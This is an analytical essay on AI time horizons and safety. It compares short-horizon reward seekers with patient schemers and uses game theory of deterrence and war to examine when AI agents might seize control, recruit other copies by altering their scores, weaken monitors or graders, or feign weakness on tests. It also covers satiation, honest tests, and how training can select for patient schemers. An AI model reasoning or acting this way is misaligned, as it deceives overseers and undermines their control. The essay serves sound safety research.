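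Long episodes do not directly push a model toward goals with no time limit, because a month is very different from forever. But he thinks they make such goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets used to thinking about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If it then acquires a longer-term goal, it already has many of the habits needed to pursue it. He also suspects such a model might more easily come to care about the indefinite future, but he can't say why.

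Some tasks are too long to train on directly. A company that wants a model to maximize the company's profit over a year can't wait a year for each reward. It can instead reward the model each day according to whether that day's work seems likely to raise the year's profit. If this succeeds, Carlsmith notes, the company has deliberately created a goal that extends beyond the episode. The model may also learn the wrong goal, because the company can't easily tell from a day's work whether the model wants honest profit or wants profit no matter how much it harms others.

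MONA's approval is a daily judgment of this kind. It removes the reward for preparing a multistep hack, but the MONA paper says it does not guarantee that a model will avoid such hacks. A model that earns approval by advancing long projects could learn to care about the projects themselves, or it could learn to care only about the approval.

### Rewards that stay open

Even a one-hour task can have a long horizon if people keep revising its reward. In Cotra's story, Magma revises old rewards to punish misconduct. A company might also do this routinely to make its model better at planning. It could grade each task provisionally at once, so that training isn't delayed, and correct the grade as the results come in.

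Suppose a model fixes a program in an hour and gets a grade of 0.8. A week later the fix is still working, so the company raises the grade to 0.9. After three months an engineer finds that the fix has been corrupting data, and the company lowers the grade to 0.2. If the company trains the model on each revision, the one-hour task has become a three-month episode. If the grade always stays open to revision, a model that cares about the final grade always has a reason to guard it.

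Revising rewards late removes the protection that BoMAI and MONA offer, because BoMAI is safe only if its rewards are final when the door opens, and MONA only if approval doesn't depend on results. A deadline for revisions would limit the problem. If the company promised never to change a grade after seven days, and the model believed it, the model would gain nothing by controlling the record after that. But the company could then no longer penalize tampering it discovered later, which would weaken the deterrent against small seizures.

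### Caring about every copy

An agent's horizon can also lengthen if it counts more rewards as its own. Suppose a model can secretly weaken a grader by giving up its current grade of 0.8, and success would raise the grades of 1,000 later copies by 0.2 each. An on-episode reward seeker would refuse. A model that wanted reward for every copy would gain 200 if it succeeded, so it would try even with a 1% chance of success.

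The 2026 essay that gives on-episode reward seeking a 55% chance gives the other 45% to models that want reward beyond the episode. That includes 25% for models that hide this wish so that training won't remove it, and 20% for models that don't hide it. All three figures are the authors' tentative judgment.

They favor on-episode reward seeking mainly because they expect training episodes to affect one another more often. For example, a developer might train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating on its main task. A model that cares only about the grade for its confession will confess. A model that also wants to cheat on future tasks may keep quiet so that nobody fixes the loophole, and it will get a lower grade. Training would either narrow its concern to the current episode or teach it to hide the wider concern. The authors doubt that models will soon be good at hiding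 it. If episodes never affect one another, the wider concern doesn't lower the model's grade, so training may not remove it.

The two motives are also so similar that a small change in what a model regards as itself could turn one into the other. This could happen after training, when developers have finished most of their tests.

### Shared memory and mixed motives

Many agents keep notes that later copies read. Redwood Research worries that changes in a model's goals could spread through these notes, through shared context or through training that continues during deployment. A model with plans for the next decade has a reason to make later copies share its goals, while a model that wants only today's reward has no particular reason to do so. Even if only a few copies develop long-term goals, those goals may therefore be the ones that end up in the notes. Redwood Research is not certain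 of this, because influencing later copies can serve short-term goals too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on methods and stolen keys, but this does not show that they passed on goals.

A model may also have some long-term ambition from the start. Suppose 99% of its concern is for its current grade and 1% is for having power next year. It would rarely give up any of its grade for power, but if it could weaken a monitoring program without affecting its grade, the 1% would determine whether it did. Satiation could have a similar effect. Redwood Research describes a model that wants to influence how AI systems behave in deployment and already has nearly all the influence it can get in the near term. A slight interest in its later influence could then start to guide its choices.

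Trying to train away the problem of short-horizon models may produce models with longer horizons. Developers could detect short-horizon models with what the essay calls an honest test, in which they give a model real control over its own training in an isolated system and truthfully tell it so. An on-episode reward seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, even if this meant the company would never deploy it. But if developers keep training until no model does this, they may be left with models that distrust the offer, or with models that behave well because they want to be deployed. The second kind has a longer horizon than the model it replaced because it cares about what happens after the test.

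### Recruiting other copies

One copy with long-term goals could use many copies that have none. Suppose its plan needs 400 hours of work and every copy runs for eight. It could divide the work among 50 others and reward each one immediately, for example by altering that copy's score. If honest work has an expected score of 0.6, and helping earns 0.9 but carries a 10% chance of getting caught and receiving 0, then helping has an expected score of 0.81. Each of the 50 would therefore do better by helping, even though none cares about the plan.

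The ambitious copy has a harder problem, because any one of the 50 helpers could expose it. If each helper independently has a 10% chance of getting caught, the probability that none is caught is about 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, that probability rises to about 61%. Monitoring that fails to deter individual helpers can still stop the plan if people investigate when they catch one.

The ambitious copy could instead promise to reward its helpers after it had taken control, as an attacker might promise a monitor. Redwood Research speculates that a copy willing to wait for its reward might help without being asked, because it expected future AI systems to take over and reward whoever had contributed. Such a copy would behave much like a schemer.

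Developers can compete for the same copies by rewarding them for reporting the offer. In the example, a copy does better by reporting if it expects a grade above 0.81 for it. The developers have to give that grade before the copy's horizon ends, and the copy has to believe that they will.

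## Impatience, deterrence and the timing of conflict

Threats, like rewards, influence a short-horizon agent only if they take effect before its horizon ends. If an agent cares only about today, a penalty next month won't deter it, so people lose one of the main tools they use to stop one another from cheating. But such an agent also has less reason to start a fight that would hurt it now and benefit it later. Economists and political scientists have studied both effects in people and countries.

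### When impatience makes cheating pay

The standard model of mutual deterrence is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

If the game has no fixed end, the players can threaten lasting retaliation. Each cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) to a player with discount factor γ. Cheating brings 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

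γ ≥ 0.5.

At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14. At γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

Political scientists call the weight of later rounds in a repeated game the shadow of the future. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that players in laboratory games cheated significantly less when there was a higher chance of another round.

A discount factor of 0.5, which corresponds to an effective horizon of two rounds, is enough for deterrence only if the victim retaliates in the next round. If the victim takes k rounds to respond, the cheater collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes γ^k ≥ 0.5. With a ten-round delay, γ has to be at least 0.933. If a round lasts an hour and people take eight days to respond, as OpenAI did in July, the threat deters only agents with an effective horizon of at least 277 hours, or about eleven and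 a half days.

A known deadline weakens the threat further. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players cheat in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. An on-episode reward seeker that knows when its episode ends is in a similar position.

Impatience can also make a seizure more destructive. Suppose a robber can take a village's whole harvest of 100 once, after which the villagers leave, or can take 40 every year. Taking everything is better for the robber if the discount factor γ is below 0.6. The economist Mancur Olson drew a similar distinction between roving bandits, who take everything because they won't be there next year, and stationary bandits, who have a reason to leave people enough to keep producing.

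### When impatience keeps the peace

The threat of retaliation can deter defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because the victim can still retaliate, but a war can remove that ability. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents a model of conflict in which players waste more resources the more they value the future. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) argues that two sides can go to war without misjudging each other, because the winner may gain a permanent advantage.

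For example, suppose two sides compete for a prize of 100 in every period, and each spends 10 on arms because neither can trust the other to disarm. In peace they split the prize evenly, which leaves each with 40. A war destroys 50 of the current prize, and each side has an even chance of winning what remains, so fighting yields an expected 15 in that period. From then on the winner gets the full 100 without having to arm and the loser gets nothing, an average of 50. War is better when

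15 + 50γ/(1 − γ) > 40/(1 − γ),

which means γ above about 0.714. At γ = 0.9, war is worth 465 and peace 400. At γ = 0.5, war is worth 65 and peace 80.

Together, the two sides gain from war only because they no longer have to spend 20 on arms in each later period. The fighting costs them 50 once, so they have to care about enough later periods to recover it. If they could trust each other to disarm, war would have no advantage.

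Skaperdas (2008), in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*, analyzes a similar case with only two periods, where both sides prefer war if γ is above 0.5. He thinks this helps explain why the median civil war lasts seven years. If wars happened only because each side misjudged the other's strength, fighting should soon correct the mistake.

McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, tested the idea on 72 students. In each round, a pair could split 100 points, and each student lost 30 points, which represented spending on arms. Either student could instead force a coin flip for the whole prize. The winner lost another 30 points in the first round but received all 100 points in every later round, with nothing deducted for arms. A computer decided at random whether another round followed. Forcing the flip earned more points on average whenever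 the chance of another round was above one in three.

| Chance of another round | Choices in favor of the coin flip | Pairs that split the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more when the game could continue, though raising the chance of continuing from 50% to 75% made little further difference. The stakes were small, and the rules prevented a loser from ever retaliating. The experiment also varied how long the games were likely to last, not how patient the students were. So it is better evidence that people can follow this reasoning than that real wars start because of it.

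Outside the laboratory, the loser of a war may recover. If the loser in the earlier example recovers in only two periods, the war costs the two sides 50 and saves them at most 40, so neither would fight, however patient. A takeover leaves no chance of recovery, so this argument for preferring impatient AI systems applies more to takeover than to smaller seizures.

Patience can also increase arms spending in peacetime. In a version of the model where each side chooses how much to spend on arms, McBride and Skaperdas find that raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles both sides' spending. But Skaperdas notes that patient adversaries have more reason to invest in institutions that help them compromise.

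### An impatient agent and patient people

The two sides in these examples are equally patient, but people may care about the coming decades while an AI agent cares only about today. If the people in the war example have a γ of 0.95 and must split the prize evenly, peace is worth 800 to them and war is worth 965, so they would have a reason to start the war even if the agent had none.

An uneven split can prevent this. In the example, each side accepts peace if it keeps at least 15 + 35γ per period after paying for its arms. The people need at least 48.25, and an agent with a γ of 0.3 needs only 25.5. Peace gives them 80 to share, which is enough for both. In general, a peaceful split exists if the average of the two discount factors is below about 0.714. An agent's impatience can therefore make peace possible even when people are patient, but the agent gets the smaller share. This resembles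 Holtman's point that people could exploit an agent's short horizon in a fight.

The two sides still have to agree on the split. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that countries almost always face this problem before they can cooperate, because they could write any treaty in many ways and disagree about which is best. The more future payoffs matter to countries, the easier a treaty is to enforce, but each country also has more reason to delay agreement and hold out for favorable terms. He thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than earlier theories of cooperation.

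Suppose one side can accept terms worth 4 per period now, or refuse for one period in the hope of getting terms worth 6. If it thinks the other side has a 25% chance of giving in, refusing is better only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.889. A more impatient agent would accept immediately, but people would find it harder to make that agent keep the agreement, because the threat of later retaliation would do little to deter it.

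### Deals with an agent that can't wait

People can still influence a short-horizon agent by rewarding it promptly. An agent with an hour left gains nothing from wages next year or property rights it could use only later, but it can still value a high grade within the hour. Mallen's essay for Redwood Research therefore proposes satiating such agents while they appear to cooperate.

Suppose honest work has an expected grade of 0.6, while cheating earns 1 if it goes unnoticed and 0 if monitoring catches it. To make cheating unattractive, monitoring has to catch at least 40% of attempts. If developers instead give 0.95 to any agent that appears to cooperate and base only the remaining 0.05 on the quality of its work, the same honest work has an expected grade of 0.98, and monitoring needs to catch only 2% of attempts. Satiation also protects against bribes from people or other AI systems, because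 even a guaranteed perfect grade would add only 0.02.

Mallen suggests that satisfying a model's desire for high scores could also let it concentrate on the work, if it mostly wants to help. But he acknowledges that satiation might make a model less useful. A pure reward seeker would still try to earn the last 0.05 because it wants nothing else, while a model with other interests might not.

Satiation is practical only if the agent wants something developers can easily provide. Some models might want to keep doing the most important work throughout deployment, and satisfying them would mean giving that work to models with the wrong motives. An agent that is nearly certain it can seize control might also do so to gain the last 0.02, which Mallen calls outcome enforcement. He considers satiation speculative and expects that at best it would extend the period in which such models cooperate.

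The agent also has to believe the offer. Developers who have trained a model to trust what they say about rewards could then lie to it in deployment. Mallen expects that models able to learn during deployment would eventually discover this and stop trusting developers' promises. He recommends that developers reserve a part of their instructions where everything they say about rewards is true.

Rewarding an AI promptly is difficult when nobody can judge its work promptly. A plan for making AI systems safer might look excellent today and turn out a year later to have failed. Mallen suggests linking short-term forecasts of the long-term result. For example, developers could grade the plan today using a forecast of how well it will have worked after a year. Next month they could grade that forecast against a newer one, and continue until they know the result. Each agent would then work toward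 the one-year result but receive its reward within a month.

He would not make such long-term measures the main incentive. If an agent found a way to game one, the damage could be greater, and models might become more responsive to long-term offers from outsiders.

### Acting now or waiting

Patience also affects when an agent tries to seize control. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success now and an 80% chance in three years, and success is worth 1 whenever it happens. An agent with a γ of 0.95 per year values the later attempt at 0.95³ × 0.8, or about 0.69, so it waits. Any agent with a yearly γ above 0.5 would do the same. An agent with a one-year horizon has to act now or never, and if it expects more than 0.1 from honest work, it never acts.

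Waiting is riskier if developers might replace or retrain the agent first. If there is a 50% chance of this each year, the agent with a γ of 0.95 values the later attempt at only about 0.09, so it prefers to act now. Developers often replace their leading models within months. A patient model might therefore act as hastily as an impatient one, unless it expects later models to share its goals.

Carlsmith describes a reason for schemers to be cautious. If people caught one planting a security hole, they could use the case to warn others and study how the scheming arose, which would make later attempts harder. A schemer might therefore avoid misbehaving until it was extremely confident it would not get caught. Until then it would be about as safe as an on-episode reward seeker, but people would have less warning of what it might do later.

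Short-horizon agents would probably make more attempts, but weaker ones. If they make 20 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within three years is 26%, well below the patient agent's 80%. With 200 attempts a year, it rises to 95%. But the comparison depends mostly on whether people learn from failed attempts. If they notice every failure and fix enough to halve the next attempt's chances, the overall chance of success never exceeds about 1%, however many attempts follow.

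Mallen expects the early misbehavior of short-horizon models to be easy to notice, but he is less confident that companies will respond well. Perhaps no single incident will look bad enough to make a company stop and work out how to avoid such motives. OpenAI, for example, let its test continue after finding the agents' first message board in June. If companies did take the evidence seriously, Mallen thinks it could justify a pause, or more expensive safety work such as closer oversight of training and more auditing after release.

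### Honest tests

Developers can test a model for reward seeking before it misbehaves. They can offer it control of its reward process, as in the honest test described earlier, or put it in an episode that actually rewards dishonest or harmful behavior and give it credible evidence of this. Carlsmith, who credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, expects an on-episode reward seeker to reveal itself in either case. Unlike a trap, an honest test works only if the model believes a true offer, and a model that developers have often deceived is less likely to believe one.

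The same approach can reveal what a model can do. Carlsmith imagines developers who want to know whether a model can hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check for the banana, so they can promise full reward for it. An on-episode reward seeker would do its best, while a schemer might fail on purpose to hide its abilities.

A model can also have a short-term goal other than reward. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants to follow its curiosity during the current episode, even if that means being dishonest. Given the chance, it would follow its curiosity even if it knew it would receive a negative reward, because it doesn't care how training changes it afterward. Developers would learn what it wanted, but Carlsmith warns that training it in response could produce a reward seeker or a schemer.

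Honest tests are less reliable for schemers. Developers don't know what a schemer wants, so they don't know what to offer it. Even if they guessed correctly, it might expect to gain more by continuing to pretend. For example, the patient agent that values a takeover in three years at 0.69 would reveal itself only for an immediate offer worth more than 69% of a successful takeover, while an on-episode reward seeker would do so for a slightly better grade.

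### Punishing early attempts

Cotra warns in her essay on Cold Takes that penalizing a model in training when it is caught trying to seize control would probably select for patience, because a coup too quick for developers to correct would still go unpunished.

Mallen describes a similar problem. Suppose a model cheats throughout training but behaves well whenever developers inspect it closely. If developers repeatedly select models like this, they favor those that deliberately balance cheating and good behavior to get deployed, which means the models care about something beyond the current episode. Both arguments concern the incentives that training creates, and it is uncertain how strong the effect would be.

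Suppose that among 100 candidate models, 70 are short-horizon reward seekers, 10 are patient schemers and 20 are honest. In each round of testing, developers catch and discard 90% of the reward seekers but only 5% of the schemers.

| Kind of model | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon reward seekers | 70 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Patient schemers | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
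| Honest models | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Two rounds of testing raise the honest share from 20% to 67%, but they also raise the share of schemers from 10% to 30%, and nearly all the remaining dishonest models are patient. If a schemer is more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as a short-horizon reward seeker, a randomly chosen surviving model is more dangerous on average than one chosen from the original 100.

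Actual training is less predictable because developers change models as well as discard them. A penalty might make a short-horizon model honest, more patient, or better at hiding. Training with better oversight could increase the number of honest models at the start, and better detection would leave fewer schemers at the end.

Honest tests can cause the same problem. Mallen expects the selection effect to be especially strong if developers check the results throughout training and keep adjusting the model's incentives in response. Selection still occurs if developers use the tests only to decide whether to release a finished model, but discard every model that fails and train new ones until one passes. With the proportions and detection rates in the example, the first model to pass would be a patient schemer 26% of the time.
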